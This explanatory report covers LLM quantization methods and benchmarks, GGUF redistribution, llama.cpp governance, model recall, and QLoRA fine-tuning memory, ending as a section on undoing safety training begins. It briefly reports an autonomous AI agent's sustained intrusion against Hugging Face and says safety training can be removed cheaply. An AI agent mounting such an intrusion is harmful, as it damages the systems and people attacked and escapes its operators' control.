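Suppose two weights of 0.33 and 0.24 must each be rounded to a multiple of 0.1. Plain rounding gives 0.3 and 0.2. If both inputs are 1, the weighted sum is 0.50 instead of 0.57. Now suppose that in the calibration text the two inputs are similar in size and have a correlation of 0.9. After rounding the first weight down by 0.03, GPTQ adds 0.9 × 0.03 = 0.027 to the second, making it 0.267, which rounds up to 0.3. The sum is now 0.60, which is closer to 0.57, although the second weight is further from its original value than it was with plain rounding.

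For a whole layer, the correction uses the matrix H = 2XXᵀ, which records how strongly each pair of inputs varies together. After rounding weight number q, GPTQ changes all the weights it has not yet rounded by:

δ = −(w_q − rounded w_q) / [H⁻¹]_qq × (column q of H⁻¹)

Here [H⁻¹]_qq is the qth number on the diagonal of the inverse of H. The full algorithm works as follows:

1. It computes H from the calibration inputs and adds a small constant to the diagonal, because rounding errors in the arithmetic can otherwise ruin the result on large models. It then prepares the inverse in a numerically stable form, the Cholesky decomposition.
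2. It rounds the first column of the layer's weight matrix, which holds one weight for each output.
3. It spreads the resulting errors over the remaining columns in the same block of 128, using the formula above.
4. When it has finished the block, it updates all later columns in one go and starts on the next block.

An older method, Optimal Brain Quantization, used the same correction but always quantized the weight with the smallest error next. Each output therefore had its own order and its own inverse to update. Frantar and colleagues found that a fixed order worked almost as well in large layers. All outputs could then share one inverse, which reduced the work by a factor of thousands. Updating in blocks of 128 saved more time, because a graphics card would otherwise spend most of its time moving the matrix in and out of memory.

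GPTQ could quantize a model with 175 billion parameters in about four hours on a single A100. OPT-175B needs five A100s at 16 bits, but at 3 bits its weights take about 66 GB and fit on one. On A100s, the 3-bit model generated text about 3.25 times as fast as the 16-bit model, entirely because the GPU had less data to read from memory. The GPU still had to convert the weights back to 16 bits before multiplying.

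### AWQ

Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, started from a different observation, that a few weights matter far more than the rest and can be identified by their inputs. They quantized OPT-6.7B to 3 bits and measured its perplexity, roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each step (lower is better). The original model scored 10.86, and simple rounding raised this to 23.54. They then kept 1% of the weight channels (the weights that share an input) at 16 bits. Choosing the channels with the largest weights barely helped, at 22.37, and choosing at random didn't help at all. Choosing the channels with the largest inputs lowered perplexity to 11.39.

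But mixing 16-bit and 3-bit weights in one matrix is awkward for a graphics card. AWQ gets the same benefit by multiplying the important weights by a factor before rounding and dividing their inputs by the same factor. In the block of eight weights above, 0.04 rounds to zero. Doubling it gives 0.08, which rounds to 0.1. Halving its input then makes it act like a weight of 0.05, so the error is 0.01 instead of 0.04. The largest weight in the block is still 0.70, so the scale stays the same and the other weights round as before.

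If the factor is too large, a multiplied weight becomes the largest in its block and makes the scale coarser for its neighbours. In Lin and colleagues' tests on OPT-6.7B, doubling the important channels gave a perplexity of 11.92, and quadrupling them gave 12.36. AWQ therefore sets each channel's factor to its average input size raised to a power between 0 and 1, and tries several powers to find the one that changes the layer's output least. This search gave a perplexity of 11.39 again, with every weight at 3 bits.

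Lin and colleagues argue that GPTQ can fit its corrections too closely to the calibration text and do worse on other material, while AWQ uses the calibration text only to measure average input sizes. Neither method was consistently better in later tests on reasoning models, described below.

### GGUF and its block formats

Most self-hosters get their quantized models in GGUF, the format that llama.cpp now uses. Hobbyists produce GGUF files for almost every new model. Each file starts with a version number and a list of properties, such as the model's architecture and vocabulary, followed by the weights. The specification, *gguf.md*, lists the aims of the design: to keep everything in one file, to let developers add properties without breaking old files, and to let the operating system map the file directly into memory so the program doesn't have to copy it first.

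GGUF is only a container, and the weights inside can be in any of several dozen formats. The oldest, such as Q4_0, work like the example above, with one scale for each block of 32 weights. K-quants make the scales themselves cheaper. In April 2023, ikawrakow (2023), in *QX_4 quantization*, proposed grouping blocks into "super-blocks" and quantizing the scales of the blocks inside, which the developer expected to help most at 2 and 3 bits. The 2-bit k-quant shows why. It divides 256 weights into 16 blocks of 16, each with a scale and an offset that shifts the block's range away from zero. At 16 bits each, the scales and offsets would add 2 bits per weight and double the size of the file. The k-quant stores them in 4 bits each, plus two 16-bit numbers for the super-block:

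(256 × 2 + 16 × 8 + 32) / 256 = 2.625 bits per weight

I-quants go further by rounding weights in groups. *Llamas on the Web* (2026) explains that they usually take eight weights together and store the number of the closest match in a fixed list of patterns, called a codebook. A codebook of 256 patterns needs only 8 bits for all eight weights, or 1 bit each, not counting signs and scales. This takes fewer bits than rounding each weight separately because the codebook leaves out many combinations that rarely occur.

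The names of these formats can mislead buyers, because a "3-bit" file can take more than 4 bits per weight. Kurt converted Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model from 2024, to the small, medium and large versions (S, M and L) of the 3-bit k-quant. The file sizes work out at 3.6, 4.0 and 4.3 bits per weight.

These formats can also use a calibration text. A tool in llama.cpp runs the model on a sample text and records the average squared input for each column of weights in a file called an importance matrix. When the program then chooses the scale for a block, it minimizes the sum of the squared errors, each multiplied by the weight's importance. In the block of eight weights, a scale of 0.11 would restore −0.33 exactly but raise the average error from 0.020 to 0.026. This is worthwhile if −0.33 is multiplied by much larger inputs than the other weights are. The text has to resemble what the model will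 be used for, since a sample of English prose gives little indication of which weights matter for code or Chinese.

Two other formats are common on particular hardware. MLX uses simple blocks with a scale and an offset, and can quantize a model while loading it. ExLlama, a program for Nvidia cards, originally used GPTQ files. Its later formats vary the number of bits from layer to layer, so a user can choose an average, such as 4.3 bits, to fill a card's memory exactly.

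### MXFP4, NVFP4 and models trained for 4 bits

All the formats described so far save memory and the time spent reading weights, but the processor still multiplies at roughly 16 bits. Newer chips can multiply 4-bit numbers directly, using a floating-point format with a sign and eight magnitudes (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6). The values are closer together near zero, where most weights are.

MXFP4 and NVFP4 both use these values but differ in their scales. MXFP4, an open standard from a group of companies that includes Microsoft and Nvidia, has one power-of-two scale for every 32 weights and takes 4.25 bits per weight. NVFP4, Nvidia's own format, has a finer 8-bit scale for every 16 weights and another scale for the whole matrix, and takes 4.5 bits per weight. For the block whose largest weight is 0.70, the MXFP4 scale would be 0.125, and 0.70 would become 6 × 0.125 = 0.75. The NVFP4 scale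 can be close to 0.117, which restores the weight almost exactly.

When a chip also stores the layer's inputs in 4 bits, it can do the whole multiplication at 4 bits. This speeds up prefill and serving many users, as well as decoding for a single user. Knoop and Holtmann (2026), in *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, tested NVFP4 on Nvidia's RTX 50 series of consumer cards. Compared with 16-bit weights, NVFP4 produced 1.6 times as many tokens per second, used 41% less energy and lost 2 to 4% in quality. Javat and Kazakov also used NVFP4 for their 4-bit tests but kept the inputs at 16 bits, so the speedup came only from reading less data.

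Making such files at home is harder than running them. Javat and Kazakov found that converting an 8-billion-parameter model to NVFP4 needed more than the 32 GB of memory on an RTX 5090, so they had to rely on the few models Nvidia had already converted. At the time of their study, llama.cpp users could not use NVFP4, but by May 2026 it supported both MXFP4 and NVFP4, according to *Llamas on the Web*.

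Rounding does much less harm if the developer prepares the model for it. In quantization-aware training, the software rounds the weights each time it runs the model but applies its corrections to a more precise copy. Training therefore favors weights that still work after rounding. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, a very large MoE model, with its experts trained this way at 4 bits. *Kimi K2.6 GGUF* matches the official weights with 4-bit blocks for the experts and 8 bits for everything else, an average of 4.549 bits per weight, and calls this the "full size" version. A user who downloads it loses almost no precision, because Moonshot's own release is no more precise. OpenAI likewise recommends MXFP4 for its gpt-oss-20b, which then fits on a 16 GB card.

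### Measured quality at 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits

Hardly anyone disputes that 8-bit quantization works well. Kurt describes llama.cpp's 8-bit format as very close to the 16-bit original. The disagreement is over 4-bit quantization and whether tests of quantized models measure the right things.

Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed recent results in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*. They quantized three reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. The table shows results for two Qwen3 models, a dense one with 4 billion parameters and an MoE model with 30 billion. AIME25 is a set of 30 hard competition mathematics problems, and MBPP is a set of short Python programming tasks. The reasoning average covers six tests, including these two, and the general average covers three tests of common sense and knowledge.

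| Model | Version | AIME25 | MBPP | Reasoning average | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 16-bit | 76.7 | 92 | 72.5 | 63.7 |
| | 4-bit, plain rounding | 50.0 | 65 | 61.2 | 65.3 |
| | 4-bit GPTQ | 73.3 | 90 | 71.6 | 60.7 |
| | 4-bit AWQ | 80.0 | 94 | 73.2 | 63.3 |
| | 3-bit GPTQ | 63.3 | 88 | 67.1 | 61.0 |
| | 3-bit AWQ | 20.0 | 41 | 45.7 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3 30B | 16-bit | 86.7 | 89 | 74.8 | 73.0 |
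| | 4-bit, plain rounding | 83.3 | 93 | 75.6 | 72.3 |
| | 4-bit GPTQ | 86.7 | 90 | 74.6 | 73.0 |
| | 4-bit AWQ | 83.3 | 85 | 74.1 | 71.7 |
| | 3-bit GPTQ | 83.3 | 84 | 74.7 | 71.3 |
| | 3-bit AWQ | 73.3 | 74 | 68.4 | 68.7 |

Small differences in this table mean nothing, because chance alone can move a score by several points. One AIME25 problem is worth 3.3 points, and Lian and colleagues used only 100 questions for each of the other tests. Chance is presumably why plain rounding seems to improve the larger model. The large drops are real. At 4 bits, the larger model avoided such a drop even with plain rounding, while the smaller one needed GPTQ or AWQ. At 3 bits, AWQ severely reduced the smaller model's mathematics and code scores but barely changed its general average, so the file would have looked nearly lossless to someone who tested only common sense and knowledge.

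This explains much of the disagreement between studies. Kurt's tests of Llama 3.1 8B lean towards general knowledge and short answers, and even the 3-bit files did well. The average score fell from 69.5 at 16 bits to 68.8, 68.1 and 65.5 for the L, M and S versions of the 3-bit file. The losses were larger on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school maths problems, at 3.6, 4.5 and 9.3 points. Kurt's "3-bit" files also use more bits per weight than those of Lian and colleagues, which use only a little over 3.

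Other studies found larger losses at 4 bits. *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) used GPTQ on a small reasoning model called L1. The 4-bit version did so much worse on law-school admission questions, science and mathematics that the rest of the study used only 8 bits. *CodeQuant2* (2026) reports large drops on AIME when existing methods are applied to Qwen3 reasoning models. Its own method raised the same 4-billion-parameter model's average score by 10.6 points over its predecessor, and its score on LiveCodeBench, a harder programming test, by 15 points. The older method must therefore have lost at least that much. CodeQuant2 is also designed to handle extreme values in the layers' inputs, a problem that Lian and colleagues avoided by quantizing only the weights.

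Some models also tolerate quantization less well than others. In *New quantization types IQ2_K, IQ3_K, IQ4_K, IQ5_K*, a llama.cpp developer found that Llama 3.1 70B needs about 1 more bit per weight than the older Llama 2 70B for the same relative loss in perplexity. A likely reason is that Meta trained the newer model on several times as much text, so its weights carry more information and have less room for error. If so, results from 2023 make quantization look safer than it is for current models. The developer prefers perplexity to benchmarks because it reacts to smaller errors, but perplexity measures prediction one token at a time and is a poor guide to how errors build up over 20,000 tokens of reasoning.

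Lower precision can also make a model write more. Lian and colleagues counted the reasoning tokens before each answer and found that quantizing to 4 bits with GPTQ or AWQ increased them by 4 to 14% on average. At 3 bits, the increase for the larger model was 19% with GPTQ and 33% with AWQ. For the smaller model, the increases were 49% and 276%, respectively. On the Python programs, the smaller model's count rose from about 4,700 tokens to nearly 50,000 with 3-bit AWQ. The extra text was mostly repetition and rechecking.

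Longer output can cancel the gain in speed. On one reasoning test, the smaller model took 285 seconds at 16 bits and 292 at 4 bits, although the 4-bit version generated each token up to 1.4 times as fast. In the worst case, the 3-bit AWQ version produces about 3.5 times as many tokens as the 4-bit one, but its smaller file makes generating each token at most 1.3 times as fast, so an answer takes more than twice as long and is more often wrong. The longer text also enlarges the KV cache, which uses some of the memory saved by quantization.

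For code, the evidence is enough to rule out plain rounding at 4 bits for small models but doesn't settle which method is best. *Is Quantization a Deal-breaker?* (2025) chose AWQ for its study of programming models partly because AWQ had kept more accuracy than GPTQ on MBPP in earlier tests. In Lian and colleagues' results for the smaller model, AWQ is slightly ahead on MBPP at 4 bits but 47 points behind at 3 bits.

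Quantization has been tested least on long prompts. AIME answers of about 20,000 tokens test how a model writes at length, but not whether it can still find a detail in a long document. Knoop and Holtmann quantized the KV cache to 8 bits to fit contexts of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens on 16 GB cards, and cite evidence that this preserves over 99% of accuracy. That evidence comes from MMLU, HellaSwag and GSM8K, whose questions are short, so it is weak evidence of accuracy in the long contexts for which people use the technique.

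Recent scores for whole models at 2 bits are also hard to find. Frantar and colleagues got usable results in 2022 with very small blocks, on models that were probably easier to compress than today's. Javat and Kazakov treat 2-bit files as a way to fit models with 70 or 80 billion parameters on 32 GB cards at lower quality, but they measured only speed and energy. The 2-bit files that became popular in 2025 were mostly of MoE models and kept many layers at higher precision.

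A buyer with a fixed amount of memory usually chooses between a large model at few bits per weight and a small one at many. Qwen3 30B takes about 12 GB at a little over 3 bits per weight, while Qwen3 4B takes 8 GB at 16 bits. The larger model still scored higher when quantized with GPTQ, by 2 points on the reasoning average and nearly 8 on the general average, but it fell 4 points behind on reasoning when quantized with AWQ.

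## 2023 onwards: The hobbyists who convert and redistribute models

Most self-hosters never quantize a model themselves. They download a converted file, usually from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. The model's developer has seldom done the conversion. In August 2026 the site held 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, and Qwen had published only 54 of them, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's mid-year report.

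### From release to a stranger's computer

A developer such as Qwen uploads 16-bit weights, a file that describes the layers and another that defines the tokens. llama.cpp needs code for the model's architecture before it can run the model. A hobbyist then runs a script that packs everything into a 16-bit GGUF file, and a second program rounds the weights to make each of the smaller versions.

The table shows these steps for Qwen 3.8 27B. The times are rough estimates for a fast desktop computer with a 100 Mbit/s connection, assuming an average size of 18 GB for bartowski's thirty or so files.

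| Step | Who does it | Time | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the design to llama.cpp | core team and volunteers | none for a familiar design, up to months for a new one | small errors that make answers worse without stopping the program |
| Download and convert | uploader | 73 minutes, then a few more | wrong token settings or prompt format |
| Make the importance matrix | uploader | minutes to hours | unsuitable calibration text |
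| Round to each size | uploader | minutes per file | too few bits for sensitive layers |
| Upload all sizes | uploader | 12 hours | incomplete or mislabelled files |
| Download and load the 4-bit file | user | 24 minutes | too little memory, or an outdated program |

The first step causes the long delays. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released a 32-billion-parameter model built on an older Qwen design, and the account lmstudio-community posted GGUF files the same day. Qwen3-Next, released in September 2025 with a new mixture of full and linear attention, did not run in llama.cpp until late November. Such delays matter because engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face (2026).

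Conversion errors can be hard to notice. When Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, the first GGUF files lacked the rules for splitting text before turning it into tokens. The models still wrote fluent English but made more mistakes, for instance in arithmetic. The llama.cpp developers fixed the problem at the end of the month, and uploaders had to reconvert their files. People who had already downloaded a faulty file kept it until they heard about the fix.

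Users can choose how much of the last step to do themselves. llama.cpp runs from the command line and can fetch a file from Hugging Face by name. Ollama has its own catalogue and downloads a model with one command, while LM Studio combines search, download and chat in a desktop app. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) points out that Ollama and LM Studio both rely on llama.cpp to run models. A fault in llama.cpp can therefore affect people who have never heard of it.

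### The forum and the uploaders

Much of the checking happens on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum that opened in March 2023, shortly after the LLaMA leak. Members compare files, report broken ones and post how fast models run on their own hardware. When the forum reached 500,000 users, its moderators opened a chat server with a bot for trying out models. Tokenfeed links the new server to the forum's growth, which had diluted the technical discussion.

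Most members first relied on TheBloke, the account of the British developer Tom Jobbins. During 2023 Jobbins published thousands of quantized models, often in GPTQ, AWQ and GGUF versions, partly supported by a grant from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The uploads stopped in January 2024. Bartowski and others soon took up the same work, which is some evidence that no single uploader is indispensable. The tools are free, and quantizing a model takes far less computing power than training one.

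Unsloth's developers began by posting their fine-tuning library on the forum. They later moved into converting models and reported which layers need to keep their original precision. Hugging Face's August report, quoted by Constellation Research, ranks Unsloth third among sources of derivative models, behind Qwen and Google. Unsloth's conversions also advertise its software, so the company has a reason to keep converting models that a volunteer may lack.

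### Counting the copies

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025, counting at most one download of a model per user per day. Among models created in the last year of that period, the lmstudio-community account, which trains no models of its own, had 16.4% of downloads, more than the official accounts of DeepSeek (9.6%) and Qwen (4.6%) combined. In a sample of the most popular models, quantized versions rose from 3.8% of downloads in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025.

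The number of files has grown quickly too. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue (2026), counted 176,000 public GGUF models in May 2026. About 5,100 new ones appeared each month from October to February, and about 9,200 a month in March and April. The AI Wire reports 464% growth in seven months for repositories that declare GGUF as their library. By Delangue's counts, growth over the same months was roughly 40%, so most of the increase The AI Wire reports probably comes from new labels on existing files.

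Counts of derivative models vary just as much with the definition. In March 2026, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or over 200,000 when it included every model tagged Qwen. The August report gives 151,448. By December the figure had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), an article on the company's autumn report. Alibaba claimed over 300,000 in August, as Fortune (2026) reported. *The ATOM Report* (2026) excludes GGUF and MLX re-uploads from its derivative counts, which makes sense for measuring new development but omits the files that most self-hosters use.

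Downloads are an even weaker guide to how many people run capable models at home. Alibaba claims 3 billion downloads in six months, while *The ATOM Report* counts a little over 3 billion in more than two years for about 1,500 leading models from all developers. Automated systems account for many downloads. One small model for comparing texts had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. Models with under 1 billion parameters make up 83% of all-time downloads, and those with over 100 billion make up 1%.

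### Who maintains llama.cpp

Nearly all these GGUF files depend on one program, llama.cpp. In an August 2026 study, Lee and colleagues collected the 7,681 code contributions that its maintainers accepted between March 2023 and March 2026. They sorted the contributions by the files each one changed, and the contributors by core team membership, email address or stated employer. They also read company announcements, blogs and project discussions for evidence of motives.

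Individuals wrote about 65% of the contributions in the project's first quarters and about 30% by 2026. The core team and company employees wrote a growing share of the rest. The amount that individuals contributed may not have fallen, since the study reports shares and the project grew. The boundary between the groups is uncertain because some contributors state no employer.

The program, which began on ordinary processors, supported 17 kinds of hardware by March 2026. The four manufacturers' systems with the most contributions were:

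| Hardware code | Accepted contributions | Share of program downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (CUDA) | about 800 | 24.3% |
| Apple (Metal) | about 420 | 8.7% |
| Intel (SYCL) | about 280 | 4.5% |
| Huawei (CANN) | about 130 | 6.3% |

The core team and outsiders wrote most of the CUDA code, with Nvidia's engineers contributing a minority. The most active individual was a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. AMD and the Chinese card maker Moore Threads added thin layers that translate CUDA commands for their own cards, so work done for Nvidia's cards also benefits theirs. Nvidia put its effort into Vulkan, a system meant to work on any maker's graphics card, and by 2026 it supplied about half of the contributions there. One Nvidia contribution added a faster method of matrix multiplication that works only on Nvidia hardware, and another contributor promptly asked for a version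 that all makers could use.

Model developers do much less. The program supports 104 model families, and Lee and colleagues looked at the 69 with at least five accepted contributions. The typical developer made none of the contributions to its own family, and developers together made 6.7%. The core team made 34.4%, and people of unknown affiliation made 30.2%. A developer can therefore release a model and leave the work of making it run at home to people it doesn't pay. Chinese companies account for 36 of the supported designs, the largest group, and 16 of those were added in the six months to March 2026.

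Gerganov founded the company ggml.ai in June 2023 with backing from the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. Their money gave the project a start but no lasting income. In February 2026, Gerganov and the core team became employees of Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *GGML and llama.cpp join HF* (2026) says that little will change for the project and that the team will still spend all its time on it. Hugging Face and the team also plan to make adding a new model nearly automatic, and gihyo.jp's *llama.cpp開発を牽引してきたggml.aiがHugging Faceに合流* (2026) says quantized versions should appear sooner as a result.

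### Does copying protect users from control?

Lee and colleagues argue that running models locally frees people from cloud providers but moves control to the companies that supply the necessary hardware and software. Hardware makers influence which devices run models well. Hugging Face hosts the models, wrote the script that converts them, added the function that downloads them, and now employs the people who maintain the program. Each of these helps users, but Lee and colleagues argue that together they make Hugging Face's conventions very hard to avoid.

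Anyone can copy llama.cpp's code under its permissive licence, and a copy on a disk keeps working without an account or a connection. The program opens any local GGUF file, and changing one setting lets it download from ModelScope, Alibaba's rival to Hugging Face. ikawrakow, who designed the k-quants, has developed a substantial independent version since 2024 with additional formats.

But a copy preserves the program only as it was when copied. Anyone replacing the core team would have to keep adding model families, recently about three a month from Chinese companies alone, and repair code for 17 kinds of hardware. ikawrakow's version also shows the strength of a common standard, since most uploaders avoid its newer file formats because the main program can't open them. If Hugging Face neglected llama.cpp, self-hosters would keep their existing models but could have to wait longer to use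 new ones.

The case against hardware makers is weaker. Nvidia's share of the Vulkan work reflects how much work it does, but the maintainers still decide what to accept. Nvidia's special method is optional, and support for the version open to all makers followed within weeks. The study's data end about a month after the Hugging Face takeover, too early to show any effect on the project. They do show that the project depends unusually heavily on a few maintainers, which would be a problem under any owner.

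Lee and colleagues propose to reduce it through public money for maintenance and a US Federal Trade Commission inquiry into dependence on particular formats. They would also require developers of models above a certain size to supply conversion scripts and tested code for at least one system other than CUDA. The last proposal fits their evidence best, since developers now do little of this work, but it might discourage some from releasing weights at all.

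Dependence on one site is also a security risk. The AI Wire reports that an autonomous AI agent carried out a sustained intrusion against Hugging Face in 2026. When closed models refused to analyse the captured attack code, the company's staff ran a quantized open model, GLM-5.2, on their own machines.

### Recalling a model

The same ease of copying makes a released model almost impossible to recall. A hub can delete a repository, close an account or require users to identify themselves before downloading. It can find exact copies by their digital fingerprints, and many converted versions by a tag that names the parent model. But every conversion produces a different file, so the fingerprints don't match, and an uploader can leave out the tag or change the name. If Hugging Face deleted Qwen's own 54 GGUF repositories, more than 99.8% of the conversions would still be online.

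Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2 in April 2024 and withdrew it about a day later, saying that they had missed a required test for toxic output. Users already had copies and the licence allowed redistribution, so they put the weights back on Hugging Face and went on making quantized versions. Many Qwen models have a similar licence, Apache 2.0, whose copyright permission is irrevocable. The developer therefore has no copyright claim against people who follow the licence's terms, although a hub can still choose to remove such a model or be required to by law.

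Copies also exist outside the hub, on rival sites, in file-sharing networks and on private disks that no one has listed. The 4-bit Qwen 3.8 27B fits on a 32 GB memory stick. The largest open-weight model that a Chinese lab released between January and August 2026 had 2.78 trillion parameters. At 4.5 bits per weight, it takes up about 1.6 TB, so even that model fits on a single 2 TB drive. Far fewer people will have saved it than the Qwen model, but one person with a copy and a fast connection can supply everyone else.

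Removal does have some effect. Casual users rarely look beyond the usual sites, and businesses may stop offering a model whose legal position is unclear. If only 4-bit copies survive, the original precision cannot be recovered, although people can still run the copies or convert them back to 16 bits for further training. Removal is therefore most effective before uploaders make the first conversions, which may leave only a few hours for a model with a familiar design.

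## 2023 onwards: Fine-tuning at home and the loss of safety training

Fine-tuning changes what a finished model does by training it further on new data, such as a company's support conversations. The conversions that hobbyists make change only how precisely a file stores the weights. Fine-tuning takes far more memory than running the model, so until 2023 people with a single graphics card could fine-tune only the smaller models.

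### Memory for training

A training step has three parts. First, the computer runs some text through the model and measures how badly the model predicted each token. It then works backwards through the layers to calculate each weight's gradient, which is how much a small change in that weight would affect the error. Finally, a program called the optimizer moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error.

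Gradients vary a lot from one batch of text to the next, so the common optimizer Adam smooths them. For each weight w, it keeps a running average of the gradient, m, and another of the gradient's square, v. Leaving out some small corrections, the update is:

new w = w − step size × m / √v

Both averages have to stay in memory for the whole run. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on training very large models, gives the usual accounting for Adam, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses it. Each parameter takes 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a 32-bit copy of the weight and 8 for the two averages. The total is 16 bytes, eight times what running the model at 16 bits requires. The 32-bit copy is needed because the updates are tiny, and in BF16 a change of less than about 0.2% of a weight is lost to rounding.

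The computer also has to store activations, the intermediate results of each layer, until the backward pass reaches that layer. The memory they take up grows with the length of the text and the number of texts in a batch. Software can discard most of them and recalculate them when needed, which saves memory but takes more time.

Some programs need less than the conventional 16 bytes per parameter. Red Hat (2026) measured 5 GB for weights, 5 GB for gradients and 10 GB for the optimizer while training a Granite model with about 2 billion parameters. The 20 GB total is roughly half the conventional figure for 5 GB of weights, presumably because the program kept everything at 16 bits.

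### LoRA and QLoRA

Most of this memory goes on changing the weights, so the obvious way to save it is to change fewer of them. *LoRA* (2021) leaves the original weights W frozen and adds two small matrices, L₁ and L₂, beside each large one. For inputs X and a fixed factor s, the layer's output becomes:

XW + s × XL₁L₂

A 5,000 by 5,000 matrix has 25 million weights. If L₁ is 5,000 by 16 and L₂ is 16 by 5,000, together they have 160,000 weights, and only these need gradients and optimizer state. On GPT-3, LoRA reduced the number of trained parameters by a factor of 10,000 but memory use by only a factor of three, because the frozen weights still have to be loaded.

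QLoRA shrinks the frozen weights too. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, store them at 4 bits and restore each layer to 16 bits just before using it. The gradients pass through the frozen layers to the small added matrices, called adapters, which stay at 16 bits. Three further measures save memory or reduce the loss of accuracy:

- The 16 available values follow the bell curve that trained weights usually form, so the format uses each value about equally often.
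- As in k-quants, the scale factors take fewer bits too, 0.127 per weight instead of 0.5, which saves about 3 GB on a 65-billion-parameter model.
- When a long text causes a spike in memory use, the program moves optimizer state to ordinary memory and brings it back later.

The three methods compare as follows for a model with 27 billion parameters, such as Qwen 3.8 27B. The adapters are assumed to have 0.2% as many parameters as the model, which is a common choice.

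| | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 54 GB | 54 GB | 13.9 GB |
| Adapter weights | none | 0.1 GB | 0.1 GB |
| Gradients | 54 GB | 0.1 GB | 0.1 GB |
| 32-bit copy of the trained weights | 108 GB | 0.2 GB | 0.2 GB |
| Optimizer averages | 216 GB | 0.4 GB | 0.4 GB |
| Total before activations | 432 GB | about 55 GB | about 15 GB |

Full fine-tuning therefore needs at least six data-centre processors with 80 GB each, LoRA needs one, and QLoRA fits on a gaming card. Making the adapters smaller would save little memory. When Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the adapters took 26 MB, compared with 5,048 MB for the 4-bit model and 567 MB for the working memory used to pass gradients back to the adapters. Recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them reduced that working memory to 18 MB.

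The turning point came less than three months after Meta announced LLaMA, when QLoRA made it possible for one person with a workstation to fine-tune the largest version, with 65 billion parameters. This took 24 hours on one 48 GB card, whereas full fine-tuning at 16 bits would have needed more than 780 GB of memory. With QLoRA, the 33-billion-parameter version took less than 12 hours on a consumer card.

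The quality of the results is less certain than the memory figures. Dettmers and colleagues report that their best model reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's performance on a set of chat questions, as judged by GPT-4, but they warn that such benchmarks are not trustworthy. They found that QLoRA matched full fine-tuning when every layer had adapters, but they made the direct comparisons on much smaller models. They also found that the choice of data mattered more than its quantity, since a set of 9,000 examples produced a better chatbot than one of 450,000.

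### What current tools need

Memory figures for current software roughly match the sums above. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8 Fine-tuning Guide* lists 24 GB for QLoRA on the 27B model, which leaves about 9 GB for activations and for layers that stay at higher precision. For LoRA it lists "over 36 GB", which is less than the 16-bit weights alone would need, so the figure probably applies to 8-bit weights or to a setup that moves part of the model to ordinary memory. BestHub's *From Zero to Deployment*, which restates Unsloth's advice for the older Qwen 3.5, gives 56 GB for its 27B model.

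It is unclear whether 4-bit training is good enough for these models. BestHub's guide advises against QLoRA for Qwen 3.5 because quantization causes large errors, yet Unsloth offers it for Qwen 3.8, which has the same architecture. Someone who follows BestHub's advice needs an 80 GB processor instead of a 24 GB card.

Training time is seldom the obstacle at this size. LoRA with recalculated activations takes about 6 operations per weight per token, so training the 27B model on 10 million tokens requires about 1.6 quintillion operations. A card that sustains 100 trillion operations per second would finish in four and a half hours.

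| Model | Method | Memory | Hardware that suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | QLoRA | 24 GB | one gaming card |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | LoRA | 56 GB | one 80 GB processor |
| gpt-oss-120b | QLoRA | 65 GB | one large workstation card |
| gpt-oss-120b | LoRA | 210 GB | three 80 GB processors |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671B | LoRA with offloading | 70 GB of VRAM and 1.2 to 1.3 TB of ordinary memory | three or four gaming cards in a server |
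| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | LoRA on 4-bit weights | over 1.5 TB | a rented cluster |

The figures for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models from 2025, also come from Unsloth. The software company Fixstars fine-tuned the model on a workstation with a single RTX PRO 6000, Nvidia's 96 GB professional card. Unsloth has also fine-tuned it on the DGX Spark, a small Nvidia desktop computer with unified memory. People who rent hardware tend to use more than the minimum. Databricks' *Fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B model using distributed training* spreads LoRA fine-tuning over eight H100s, Nvidia's 80 GB data-centre processors, which shortens the run.

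Offloading works for training as well as for running a model. KVCache-AI's *KTransformers Fine-Tuning × LLaMA-Factory Integration* describes a program that keeps DeepSeek-V3's experts in ordinary memory, where the CPU runs them, and puts the rest of the model on graphics cards. The program uses 70 GB of VRAM, so it needs at least three 24 GB RTX 4090s, although the developers say that two to four are enough. Their quality tests used two unusual cards with 48 GB each. Training ran at 40 tokens per second, and at that speed one pass through 10,000 examples of 512 tokens takes about 35 hours. In one test, fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about medicine in Africa from 58% to 79%. The machine also needs more than a terabyte of ordinary memory, which costs more than the cards.

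Models with trillions of parameters still need a cluster. LMSYS (2026), which develops software for serving models, trained LoRA adapters on Kimi K3 for 12 hours and raised its score on a mathematics competition from 13 to 23 problems out of 30. The model alone takes up about 1.5 TB at 4.25 bits per weight, so the run needed at least six of Nvidia's largest processors, which have 288 GB of memory each, and probably many more. Customers can avoid the hardware by using a hosted service for the same kind of training, which Fireworks AI advertises in *Kimi K3 on Fireworks*, but the provider can then see the data and refuse the job.

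### Safety training and sharing

Developers use safety training to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Published studies have found that people can undo it with far less computing power than the original training used.

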